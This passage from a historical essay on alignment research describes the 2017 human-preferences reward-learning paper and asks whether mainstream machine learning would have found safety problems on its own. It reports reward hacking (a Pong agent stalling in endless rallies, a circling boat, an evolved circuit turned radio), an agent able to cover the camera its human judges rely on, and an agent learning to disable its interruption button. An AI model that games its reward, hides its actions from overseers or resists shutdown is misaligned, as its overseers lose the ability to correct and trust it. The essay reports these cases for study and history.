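The other 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, has had far more practical influence. In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without giving them a written reward. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg were at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, had not worked on the early papers.

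The agent acts, and the system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long. The person picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer, and the agent meanwhile learns to earn a high predicted reward. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, the network estimates the chance that a person prefers clip 1 as

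$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}},$$

where each sum runs over one clip. If the clips total 2 and 1, the estimate is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers it to 71%.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on a set of simulated robotics tasks. It did less well on Atari games, and with real human judges it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the most striking demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, to do backflips, a behaviour nobody knew how to write a reward for. The researchers estimated that training on a game with 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

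When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons of clips at the start, the reward predictor learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally forever. Continuing to ask people for comparisons during training corrected this. The method works as long as people can see what is wrong in the clips, so an agent that could cover the camera would still be a problem.

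"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) credits its method to earlier research on learning from ratings and preferences, especially by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and their co-authors. It describes the method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley game, in which the human can only state preferences. It cites *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems* as reasons to worry about the wrong objective. It cites no formal safety paper from before 2016, although two of its authors had written about AIXI, and Orseau and Evans had read drafts. OpenAI later used a descendant of the method to train ChatGPT.

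### Would machine learning have found the problems anyway?

Mainstream researchers were already studying many of these problems before 2014, including safe exploration and distributional shift, without any help from theorists of superintelligence. Everyday reward hacking turned up without anyone looking for it, as when a boat in a racing game went in circles, or when an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. Juric and colleagues attribute the growth in the larger safety topics mainly to near-term uses in areas such as transport and medicine. Funding and jobs also followed the success of deep learning. On this evidence, the field would probably exist today even if nobody had published on AIXI and wireheading, though it might have a different name.

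The case that newcomers took their problems from the earlier papers is strongest for shutdown and reward tampering. No program in 2015 resisted being switched off, so experimenters could not have noticed the problem in practice. A2C learned to disable its interruption only because researchers had put a button in its environment, and they did that because Armstrong and MIRI had already stated the problem. Others might have raised it without them, since Russell was thinking about off switches by 2016, but he had spent time with the theorists by then, so his interest isn't independent evidence.

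Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, because he was crediting Yudkowsky with speeding up what Yudkowsky most feared. If Altman is right, the early network's largest effect did not come from its theorems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists MIRI's agenda, the Puerto Rico priorities and *Concrete Problems* as related agendas with common themes, but similarity and order of publication don't prove that the later agendas drew on the earlier ones.

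Christiano fits both accounts. He worked with MIRI on self-referring probabilities and reflective oracles, then led the work on human preferences, which used a method from elsewhere. In January 2023, he explained that training a system on people's evaluations of its actions was one of the simplest plausible approaches to alignment, and that he had wanted to get it working before turning to harder problems. His reason for doing the work came from the debate about alignment, but he used almost none of the earlier mathematics.
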